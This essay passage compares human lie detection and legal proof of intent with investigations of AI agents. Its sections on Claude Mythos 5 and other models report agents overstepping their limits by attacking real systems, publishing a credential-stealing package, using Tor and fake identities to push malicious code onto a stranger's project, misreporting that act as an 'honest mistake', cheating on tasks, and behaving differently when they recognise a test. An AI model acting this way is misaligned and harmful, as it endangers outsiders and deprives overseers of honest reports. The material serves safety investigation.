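
| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
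|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 |

On the sensitive setting, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The strict setting raises this to about one in 20, but most of the spies pass, so they keep their jobs and have a passed test on their record. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying.

People can use physical or mental effort to change the responses that a polygraph measures, and a trained spy has the strongest reason to learn how. The National Research Council advised that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It accepted that the polygraph may deter some people and draw admissions from others. Those benefits depend on people believing that the polygraph works, and the same belief can lead an agency to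 relax its other precautions.

### Letting a liar contradict the evidence

Interviewers can do better by changing what they ask. Suppose a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene of a crime. In the "strategic use of evidence", the interviewer keeps this back and proceeds in three steps:

1. The interviewer asks for a free account of the day.
2. The interviewer asks specific questions around the fact without revealing it. Does the suspect own a car? What does it look like? Who drove it that day, and where?
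3. Only then does the interviewer mention the witness and ask for an explanation.

An innocent person who drove past the scene has little reason to hide it, but a guilty one may leave out the trip or claim the car stayed at home. The second step also rules out excuses, such as having lent the car to a friend, before the suspect knows they need one.

Hartwig first tested the timing of disclosure. Some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others touched the same briefcase on an innocent errand. Both groups left fingerprints, so only their accounts could distinguish them. Observers who watched interviews where the evidence came out at the start were right a little over 40% of the time, compared with a little over 60% for those who watched interviews where it came out at the end.

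The full technique did much better in an experiment with 82 police trainees, published in 2006. Half of them had about three hours of training, and each trainee then interviewed one mock suspect.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments that were correct | 56.1% | 85.4% |
| Liars judged truthful | 45% | 14.3% |
| Truthful suspects judged to be lying | 42.9% | 15% |

Training cut both kinds of error, whereas making a polygraph more sensitive catches more spies and also fails more loyal staff. Still, the result probably overstates how well the technique works. When researchers repeated the test with 59 US law enforcement officers, the gain was nearly as large, but the trained officers were right only 65% of the time, compared with 43% for the untrained ones.

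Oleszkiewicz and Watson found, in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2020), that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often when interviewers reveal it late or gradually. They warn that small studies may have exaggerated the effect.

A second review, *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, covers 52 studies and about 4,370 people. Liars contradicted the evidence more than truth-tellers did, by 1.38 standard deviations (a measure of the spread within a group). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average liar contradicts the evidence more than about 92% of truth-tellers do. But when interviewers asked for the same story more than once, liars were as consistent as truth-tellers, so making a suspect repeat a story and listening for changes is a poor way to detect lying.

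Société Générale's staff took each discrepancy straight to Kerviel, which is almost the opposite of holding evidence back. American police have often worked this way too. In a study of 182 interrogations that Hartwig cites, officers typically began by presenting the evidence.

The technique needs accurate evidence. A sub-postmaster who correctly insisted that no cash was missing would have contradicted Horizon's false figures. The technique also works less well on a suspect who guesses what the interviewer knows.

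### Confessions that are false

Some people confess to things they did not do, often because confessing seems the least bad choice, as it did to Jo Hamilton. A confession made under pressure therefore needs as much independent confirmation as a denial does.

Interviews that aim to gather information produce fewer false confessions than accusatory ones, according to the description of *The Evolution of Research of Investigative Interviewing to Detect Deception*, a course from the International Association of Chiefs of Police. A course description is weak evidence, but British experience at least suggests that police lose little by giving up pressure. Manipulative tactics became much rarer after new rules, including compulsory tape recording, took effect in 1986. Earlier studies had found that 61% to 68% of suspects confessed or made some admission. Hartwig lists later figures of 46%, 55% and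 59%, and attributes the lower ones to more serious cases, in which fewer suspects confess anyway.

### What Claude Mythos 5 did

Investigators can also question an AI model, but its answers can easily mislead them, as Anthropic learned in 2026. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in "capture the flag" tests, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a secret string. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

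| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository | It was part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system after its assigned target shut down | It was part of a replica of the internet, until the model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | It was real, but part of the exercise |
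| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organisation's machine after trying to abandon its task | It was part of the exercise |

The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. The model's attack went like this:

1. It read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package, and that nobody had yet registered the package's name on PyPI, the main public source of Python software.
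2. It decided to register the name itself and publish code that would steal the credentials of anyone who installed it.
3. PyPI required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. The model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one and tried credentials for online payment services.
4. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, and published the package.
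5. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that test new packages automatically.
6. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another when its session ran out of time.

Early on, the model wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". It next acknowledged that uploading such a package to the real PyPI would be a real and unacceptable attack, then decided it was probably in a simulation. When the scanners installed its package, it treated them as actors in the exercise.

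### Anthropic withdraws its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The company said it appeared that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The press repeated this explanation. According to Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Mythos 5 uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

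In September Anthropic withdrew that confidence, admitting that it had based strong claims about Claude's beliefs only on what Claude said about them. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to hide what they did.

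In the first test behind this change, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each tool call on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question in the other 27%.

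The comparison isn't quite fair to the model. During the run, nobody asked it whether each result was real, and its instructions said it had no internet access. That would justify some extra doubt, but hardly a gap this wide after hours of contact with working websites. The test shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but not that it privately did so at the time.

Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the upload, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. About 180 actions later the figure was around 15%, and by the time the model published the package it was near zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

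### Changing the facts behind the story

If Mythos 5 uploaded the package because it thought PyPI was simulated, it should have been less willing to do so once PyPI looked real. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run from just before the model committed to its plan and editing the evidence it saw, for example by using real certificate details to make the systems look more genuine.

| Evidence in the replay | Wrote that the target might be real | Took actions outside the test environment |
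|---|---|---|
| Unedited | About 11% | About 45% |
| Edited to look more real | About 88% | About 45% |
| Edited to look more fake | Almost never | About 45% |

The edits changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. It stopped trying to upload the package by the original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

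The model may have used the simulation as an excuse, or it may have meant what it wrote but been willing to stop only if it was nearly certain of doing harm. The replays are consistent with both readings. Because the model would be reckless even under the second, the case for recklessness is stronger than the case that it was lying about its beliefs. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

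Habit may also have contributed. When researchers reminded the model that it was allowed to use only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the model took three turns between the reminder and the next decision, it stopped in only 40%.

The same kind of test supported Opus 4.7's account. It had accepted that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. In unedited replays, it engaged with the company's system about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, as expected if the model already thought the company was real. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was just reading. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model's conduct depended on permission, as its account implied, but it was still reckless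 because it almost never checked whether it had permission.

### When a model admits fault

Models can be quick to confess. Researchers told the internal research model that it had accepted evidence of a simulation too easily and explained away evidence that the internet was real, then asked whether this was biased. It conceded at least part of the charge in every answer and all of it in 60%. In 28% of answers, it also changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real.

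Opus 4.7 also backed down under further questioning. It said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had permission to enter the company's system. Researchers then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, and in every case the model conceded that it did not.

Both confessions were accurate, but both came in response to leading questions. A model that agrees with whoever is questioning it would have given the same replies. Anthropic found it reassuring that its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, admitted bias in nearly every answer when placed in the older models' transcripts. But those transcripts did contain biased reasoning, so the newer models may have been either honest or merely agreeable. Investigators could test this by making the same accusation to a model whose reasoning had been sound. If it confesses to that as well, its other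 confessions are weak evidence.

Mythos 5 was harder to persuade. It sometimes admitted a small chance of real harm, and researchers then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it retracted the admission and insisted everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or reduce its actions. In one exchange it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, but when challenged it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It also admitted possible harm about twice as often when researchers described the question as private.

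### Looking for lies inside the model

Investigators who have access to a model's internals can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of relying on its answers. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a written description of what they seem to represent. It also used the template lens, which scores how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word.

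Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did. The template lens picked up words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, versus 8.2% in similar sentences on other subjects. Both results hint that the model had doubts it did not write down.

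The outputs of both tools are only hints, because the autoencoder can make things up and the template lens gives only scores for single words. To interpret the 19%, investigators would also need to know how often the autoencoder reports a real environment when the model is in a simulation and has no reason to doubt it. The polygraph has a similar weakness, since fear of being caught and fear of being disbelieved can produce the same trace.

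Signs of rationalisation are even harder to interpret. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These phrases could reveal a hidden motive, or they may only describe the text, since the model was writing out reasons why it could continue in those answers.

Anthropic compared two groups of answers from the internal research model. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not attack a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoder found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that second group was just the remaining 15 answers, the comparison is weak, because 15 answers would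 contain no signs about half the time even if signs were equally common in both groups.

### Asking the same question a thousand times

Each question shows a human suspect something about what the investigator knows, and the suspect remembers it in later interviews. Investigators can question a model from the same point in the transcript as often as they like, and no copy has a record of what they asked the others. They can therefore try ten wordings without earlier questions revealing anything to later copies, and they can start from a point before the harmful act as well as after it.

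Asking a model the same question thousands of times at one moment gives a precise figure for that moment, but the answers don't count as thousands of independent testimonies. Investigators learn more by asking at many different points. Variation between answers isn't a sign of lying, because a model's word choice is partly random. A consistent shift between two versions of a question is more informative, as with the private question to Mythos 5.

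The wording of a question can also produce answers that look like findings. Anthropic found that a model often replied differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?" The first question reveals less about what the questioner suspects. Investigators should therefore begin with open questions, as police interviewers do, and publish the exact wording with the results.

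Strategic use of evidence, in which interviewers withhold what they know until the suspect has given an account, should transfer in part. A paused model can read its transcript and may assume that the investigator can too, so withholding facts from the transcript will rarely expose a false account. The withheld evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the logs of a company whose server the agent reached. Investigators could question several copies of the model, showing those logs to half of the copies before asking what the agent did and to the other half afterwards. A model can also contradict a log by mistake, so investigators should ask about harmless actions as well and check whether it gets those wrong as often.

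A model's later answer may not report the cause of its earlier action. When researchers ask a paused model why it acted, it reads the transcript and writes a new explanation, which may be no more than a plausible guess. Investigators can check that explanation by replaying the run with the supposed cause changed. Anthropic nevertheless trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. That ranking is questionable for deciding what a model believed, since relying on the model's written statements misled the company in July. Edited replays can also mislead, because they begin partway through a run and the model may just be continuing what it had already started.

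Investigators can also give the model a permitted way to stop and see whether it uses it. The internal research model had lost its assigned target and had no such option. When researchers replayed the run with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task during the actual incident, after accidentally cutting off its own target, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times.

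## Proving knowledge and intent without a confession

Few people accused of fraud admit meaning to deceive anyone. An honest mistake isn't fraud, so prosecutors have to prove what the accused knew and intended, usually from the person's conduct. Investigators of AI agents often have to work the same way, because a model's account of its own beliefs can be as unreliable as Claude Mythos 5's.

### What conduct shows

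English judges were listing signs of dishonest intent in 1601. In Twyne's Case, Pierce owed £400 to Twyne and £200 to another creditor. While the other creditor was suing him, Pierce secretly signed over everything he owned to Twyne. He kept the goods, sold some, and went on shearing and marking the sheep as his own. The judges noted the secrecy, the timing, Pierce's continued use of the goods, and that he had given away even his clothes. They also distrusted a clause in the deed declaring that the gift was honest, because honest deeds rarely contained one.

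Lawyers call these signs "badges of fraud". The model law that most American states have adopted against hiding assets from creditors lists 11 of them. No single badge proves fraud, because people can have innocent reasons for giving property to a relative or keeping a sale private. Several together are harder to explain. Prosecutors look for similar signs in other frauds, and most have some counterpart in an agent's behaviour:

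| Conduct | Why it suggests guilt | Innocent explanation | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | People hide what they expect others to object to | Privacy or embarrassment | Deleting the log entries that record a forbidden act |
| False documents | The forger usually knows the truth | Copying someone else's error | Inventing a test result |
| Personal benefit | It supplies a motive | Ordinary pay | A higher score, which is weak evidence because developers train agents to seek one |
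| Repeated acts | A slip rarely happens the same way many times | The same misunderstanding each time | Doing it again after a correction |
| Ignored warnings | The person had the information | Not reading or not believing the warning | Carrying on after reading that access is forbidden |

Repetition was decisive in the 1915 English trial of George Joseph Smith. His wife had drowned in her bath, which might have been an accident, but two other women had drowned in their baths after marrying him, and he had profited from all three deaths. The court let the jury hear about all of them.

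### Taking care not to find out

A person can also try to avoid learning an inconvenient fact. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company that had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. Pentalpha had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any American patent, but did not mention that it had copied SEB's design, and the lawyer found no infringement.

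The court treated this as "wilful blindness", which counts as knowledge. It set two conditions:

1. The defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact was true.
2. The defendant took deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

Someone who merely knows of a substantial, unjustified risk and goes ahead is reckless, while someone who should have seen the risk but did not is negligent. *Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the court took its test from criminal law, where these differences can decide whether someone goes to prison.

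### When the evidence is all indirect

A case built entirely on conduct can be as strong in law as one built on testimony. In *Holland v. United States* (1954), a couple who ran a hotel had grown about $32,000 richer in a year when they reported less than a third of that as taxable income. They said that much of their wealth came from savings from before the business opened. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions for tax evasion, holding that circumstantial evidence is "intrinsically no different from testimonial evidence". Either kind of evidence can mislead, since witnesses can be mistaken too, and a jury has to weigh the chance of error in both.

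The ruling also required investigators to check a suspect's explanation if they reasonably could. The Post Office would have found it much harder to prosecute sub-postmasters if it had followed that rule.

In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), shareholders accused a maker of network equipment of lying about demand for its products. To bring such a case in the United States, shareholders have to allege facts that create a "strong inference" of fraudulent intent. The Supreme Court held that judges must weigh the allegations together and consider innocent explanations. The inference of fraud must be "cogent and at least as compelling as" any innocent one.

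A tie therefore allows the shareholders to continue, but to win at trial they have to show that fraud is more likely than not. A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. AI developers could likewise require less evidence to open an inquiry than to reach a finding.

### Why the Holmes jury split

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, which claimed that its device could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops of blood. In reality the company ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Prosecutors accused Holmes of defrauding both investors and patients, and in January 2022 the jury returned different verdicts on different charges:

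| Charges | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors, and three payments by investors | Guilty on all four |
| Three other payments by investors | No agreement |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients, and three related charges | Not guilty on all four |

The evidence about investors included reports praising Theranos's technology that carried the logos of two drug companies. The companies had not written the reports, and Holmes admitted that she had added the logos. She denied that she meant to deceive anyone. On the patient charges, prosecutors had to show that she intended to cheat people she had never dealt with directly. Jurors later told reporters that they saw her as a step removed from the patients.

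The acquittals don't mean the jury thought the blood tests were accurate. Six months later, another jury convicted Holmes's deputy, Ramesh Balwani, on all 12 of his charges, including those about patients. The verdicts may have differed because Balwani had overseen the laboratory and so was closer to the faulty results, but the two juries may also have judged similar evidence differently.

Investigators should likewise judge an agent's knowledge and intent separately for each act and target. In the OpenAI incident, the evidence that agents meant to deceive the automated scorer was much stronger than the evidence that they meant to deceive people.

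### How evidence adds up, and when it doesn't

Jurors combine evidence without using numbers, but numbers make it easier to see how several weak signs can add up to a strong case and how an investigator can count the same sign twice.

Suppose an agent has deleted part of a log, and investigators want to know whether it knew this was forbidden. They set the starting odds at 1 to 20 based on similar cases, then multiply by the likelihood ratio of each finding.

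| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the agent knew |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 20 |
| It deleted only entries about its own failed commands | 5 | 5 to 20 |
| Its progress notes leave out the deletion | 4 | 20 to 20 |
| Its final report leaves out the deletion | 3 | 60 to 20 |

The resulting odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. But if the agent condensed its progress notes into its final report, anything missing from the notes would probably be missing from the report too, so the two omissions share a cause. If together they have a ratio of only 4, the combined ratio is 5 × 4 = 20, and the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%.

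The starting odds matter just as much. If they were 1 to 200, the original three ratios would give odds of only 60 to 200, or a probability of about 23%. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that reasonable observers will start out sceptical of misalignment claims, because so many alarming cases have had benign explanations, and that sensational coverage makes true cases less credible. A developer may therefore need a lot of independent evidence to persuade others even when it is right.

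### Testing a motive by changing one fact

Model forensics gives investigators a way to produce such evidence. They work in four steps:

1. Read the transcript, especially the chain of thought, and list possible reasons for the act.
2. Work out what each reason predicts the model would do in a slightly different situation.
3. Change one fact and replay the run many times.
4. Compare the results with the predictions, and repeat with the explanations that survive.

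The essay applies this to the 13% of runs in which Kimi K2 Thinking broke its instructions instead of fixing old coding errors. The task required the model to add an automatic check, which then blocked its work until it fixed the errors.

| Possible reason | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted to avoid the work | Fewer errors to fix should mean fewer workarounds | The rate fell smoothly |
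| It thought it was not supposed to fix the errors | Asked about the task as an outsider, it should sometimes advise against fixing them | It never did |
| It knew the developer would disapprove and was covering up | It should choose a narrow review of its work more often after cheating | It never chose the narrow review |

The first two results make laziness a much better explanation than misunderstanding. The third is weaker evidence against a cover-up. If a model that was covering up would still have avoided the narrow review 60% of the time, perhaps because it recognised the test, and an honest model would always have avoided it, the likelihood ratio is 0.6. Odds of 1 to 1 that the model was covering up would then fall only to 3 to 5. Repeating the test wouldn't help much if the model recognised it every time.

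The researchers looked for a cover-up as a sign that Kimi knew the developer would disapprove. But the advice Kimi gave as an outsider suggests it could tell what the developer wanted, and Kimi sometimes wrote that its own approach was "more proper" than the user's.

Investigators can also learn about intent by changing who is affected. The same essay reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that instructions rarely stopped it, but the cheating almost disappeared when the model played against a person. This suggests that the model distinguished between beating a puzzle and cheating an opponent, though the result doesn't show why.

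Nobody yet knows how often these methods reach the right answer. One way to find out is to test them on two cases that look identical but have different causes. In one such test, researchers had an agent repay a friend, and the money went to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. One version of the agent had a secret instruction to send it there. The other had seen only the wrong address and paid it in good faith. A sound investigation should accuse only the first. Real cases will be harder, because a model with its own aims would have no secret instruction for investigators to find.

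### The attack on a software maintainer

A more serious test of these methods came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well seven models could hack simulated networks. Staff had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

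In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software. Some of the details below come from XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

1. The agent failed to reach its target by permitted means. It concluded that the target fetched software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test.
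2. It used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get round GitHub's restrictions and open an account.
3. It submitted a change that contained malicious code and emailed the maintainer to urge approval.
4. An outside developer examined the change and warned that it was malicious. The agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, described the problem as an "honest mistake", and pretended to fix it while trying to add the malicious code again.
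5. It used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the change, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools to follow.

The maintainer never approved the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed the Tor traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

Some runs used faulty tasks whose instructions ruled out the only intended solution, much like the impossible tasks in the OpenAI incident. These faults can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because agents also did so in runs where they had what they needed.

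If a person had done this, a prosecutor would have almost every badge of fraud: false identities, altered records, a false excuse, and persistence after a public warning. This is strong evidence that the agent intended to get its code accepted by deception, but it does not show that the agent knew its victim was real. Authorized security testers also invent identities and lie to staff, and Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

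Mythos 5's other runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the unsanctioned actions in them may share a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. But one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

### Telling the model that the target was real

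AISI's researchers then tested whether the supposed belief in a simulation had made any difference. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, which uses the summaries made during long runs. When a transcript grows too long for a model to read at once, the software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from that.

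The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added as many as 16 statements suggesting or asserting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. In some replays they let the model continue, with another model simulating the internet. In others they stopped the replay and asked the model about the maintainer.

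With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

The researchers ran only 25 replays at each level, so a perfect score at 16 additions is compatible with a true rate of about 89%. They also scored preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every replay counted as a continuation included an actual attempt.

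The ban had a large effect on Mythos 5, far larger than the effect of facts that made the ban unnecessary. Anthropic saw something similar in the package incident, when a reminder about permitted systems stopped the model in most replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave. The most common, at 90%, was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project showed the maintainer was a bot. Another, at 83%, relied on the maintainer's public mention of AI tools. Human programmers commonly use such tools, so both facts have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and do little to distinguish a person from a bot. Both also result from the maintainer's use of AI tools, so Mythos 5 was counting the same weak evidence twice. Some of its arguments were circular, such as the claim that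 a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a real person.

All the bad arguments favoured carrying on. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task. The finding depends on their own list of what counts as a bad argument, though they published it with their reasons. Rationalisation can't explain every attack. Across the models they tested, between 11% and 57% of the replays that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the others, the model seems not to have considered such harm.

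### Why newer models attacked less

The researchers next built 100 simulated scenarios, each offering the chance to attack an outsider, and ran eight models through them.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
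| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops only when an attack is too difficult may attack once it becomes more capable. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

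Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so far more often.

A model that recognises a test may attack more freely if it thinks its target is simulated, or hold back if it thinks somebody is testing its ethics.

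Anthropic's audits suggest that its models are increasingly aware of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the share of audit transcripts in which a model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the models' behaviour. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the good conduct would continue outside a test.

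The replays of the original incident are another reason for caution. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in the 100 scenarios, but in the replays both often continued the attack Mythos 5 had begun. Some of this gap exists because preparation also counts in the replays. The newer models may also be better at refusing to start an attack than at stopping one already under way.

AISI says only that the cause is unknown, which is the better-supported position for now. Researchers could settle the matter by varying how much the scenario looks like a test while keeping the opportunity to attack the same. If the newer models attacked more often as the signs of a test disappeared, much of their earlier restraint would have come from recognising the test.

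### Whether a model can know or intend anything

Findings of knowledge and intent rely on words that people developed to describe one another. An investigator can define these words by behaviour, treating a model as knowing a fact if it has the information and uses it wherever it matters, and as intending a result if it adjusts its actions to bring that result about. Neither definition requires the model to be conscious.

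Some researchers have turned intention into a measurement. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, compares what an agent did with the best and worst it could have done. Let *P* be the chance of a harmful outcome given how the agent behaved, and *P*min and *P*max the lowest and highest chances it could have produced by behaving differently:

agency = *P*max − *P*min

intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

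Suppose a self-driving car could have made a collision anywhere from 5% to 85% likely, and drove in a way that made it 77% likely. Its agency, the width of that range, was 0.80, and its intention quotient, the share of the range it used, was 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. That is evidence of intention, because the car had a lot of influence and used nearly all of it to make a collision more likely. If the range had been 76% to 78%, the quotient would be very weak evidence. When a single event is inconclusive, the method generates similar situations and examines how the agent behaves in them.

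The calculation requires a model of everything the agent could have done, which is feasible for a car in a simulator but not for an agent on the open internet. A high quotient also doesn't show whether the outcome was a goal or a side effect. A car that drives fast to arrive on time makes a collision more likely without aiming for one.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) defines intent by roughly this test. An agent acts in order to get a result if it would have had no reason to act that way once the result was guaranteed. Investigators could try this on Mythos 5 by replaying the run with the secret string already supplied. If it left the maintainer alone, it had been attacking to solve the task. If it still attacked, investigators would need to look for another aim.

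Critics doubt that a model has anything stable enough for such definitions to describe. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises this doubt about its own method. A model might hold a belief at one point in a text but not at another, and the underlying language model may influence the text in ways that the assistant character it plays does not register. One bad act may therefore be a poor basis for predicting others.

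Mythos 5's behaviour supports the objection, because the model used the fact that the maintainer was real when answering questions but not when choosing what to do. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, although they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this. On that view, "did it know?" has no single answer, and investigators should report separately what the model could state and what affected its actions.

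In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts judge AI systems by objective standards of conduct rather than by intent, and hold the people and companies that build and use them responsible. This is a sensible way to settle who pays for the damage, but a developer also needs to know what drove the act to predict what the model will do next.

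A court asks what a defendant believed at the time, and would not convict someone merely because they would have done the same with full knowledge. A developer has good reason to care whether a model would have done the same, and the replays are most useful for finding that out. They leave open whether Mythos 5 knew during the original run that the maintainer was real, but they do show that knowing probably wouldn't have stopped it. "Reckless" is therefore a better description than "mistaken". Wilful blindness fits less well, since the model read the evidence and explained it away rather than avoiding it.

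## Weighing a missed traitor against a false accusation

Employers and developers often have to decide what to do about a suspect before anyone can prove what the suspect knew or intended. Waiting can give a guilty suspect time to do more damage, but acting early may punish an innocent one. Counterintelligence agencies, which try to catch foreign spies, have made both mistakes. In one case, they acted against an innocent person while the guilty one remained free to do more damage.

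### Nine years to catch Aldrich Ames

In April 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer in debt, sold information to the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, for $50,000. On 13 June he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the best Soviet sources working for the CIA and the FBI. Ten sources were executed because of him. The fullest public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994).

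By late 1986 the CIA knew that it had lost nearly all its Soviet agents. Betrayal by Edward Lee Howard, a former employee who had gone over to the KGB, could explain fewer than half of the losses. Yet the CIA gave the problem to a team of four, who analysed the lost cases but drew up no formal list of suspects. Managers preferred a small team because it was less likely to alert a spy inside the agency.

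The KGB also worked to mislead the investigators. It spread the word that Howard was to blame and made some arrested agents appear to be free and well. In June 1988 one of its officers told the CIA that careless methods had exposed five of the agents. Investigators spent time on this story for the next two years.

Between April 1985 and November 1993, Ames spent at least $1.4 million, while his take-home pay came to about $336,000. He told colleagues that his wife's family in Colombia was rich.

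| Date | What the CIA learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | A colleague reported that Ames was suddenly well off and that his wife's family was not | The CIA's only investigator for such cases began a financial check |
| January 1990 | The Treasury listed three large cash transactions | The investigator left for a two-month course and then had to follow other leads |
| April 1991 | Co-workers described security breaches and lavish spending, and one would not have been surprised if Ames proved to be a spy | A security officer saw no cause for concern, and Ames passed a polygraph test whose examiners had not seen the interviews |
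| July 1991 | An officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the wife's family was financially stable and well connected | The CIA put the inquiry on hold that autumn |
| August 1992 | Ames's bank deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat | He became the main suspect, but FBI headquarters did not hear of it until January 1993 |

The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994. The evidence that finally exposed him, the match between deposits and meetings, had been available since 1986.

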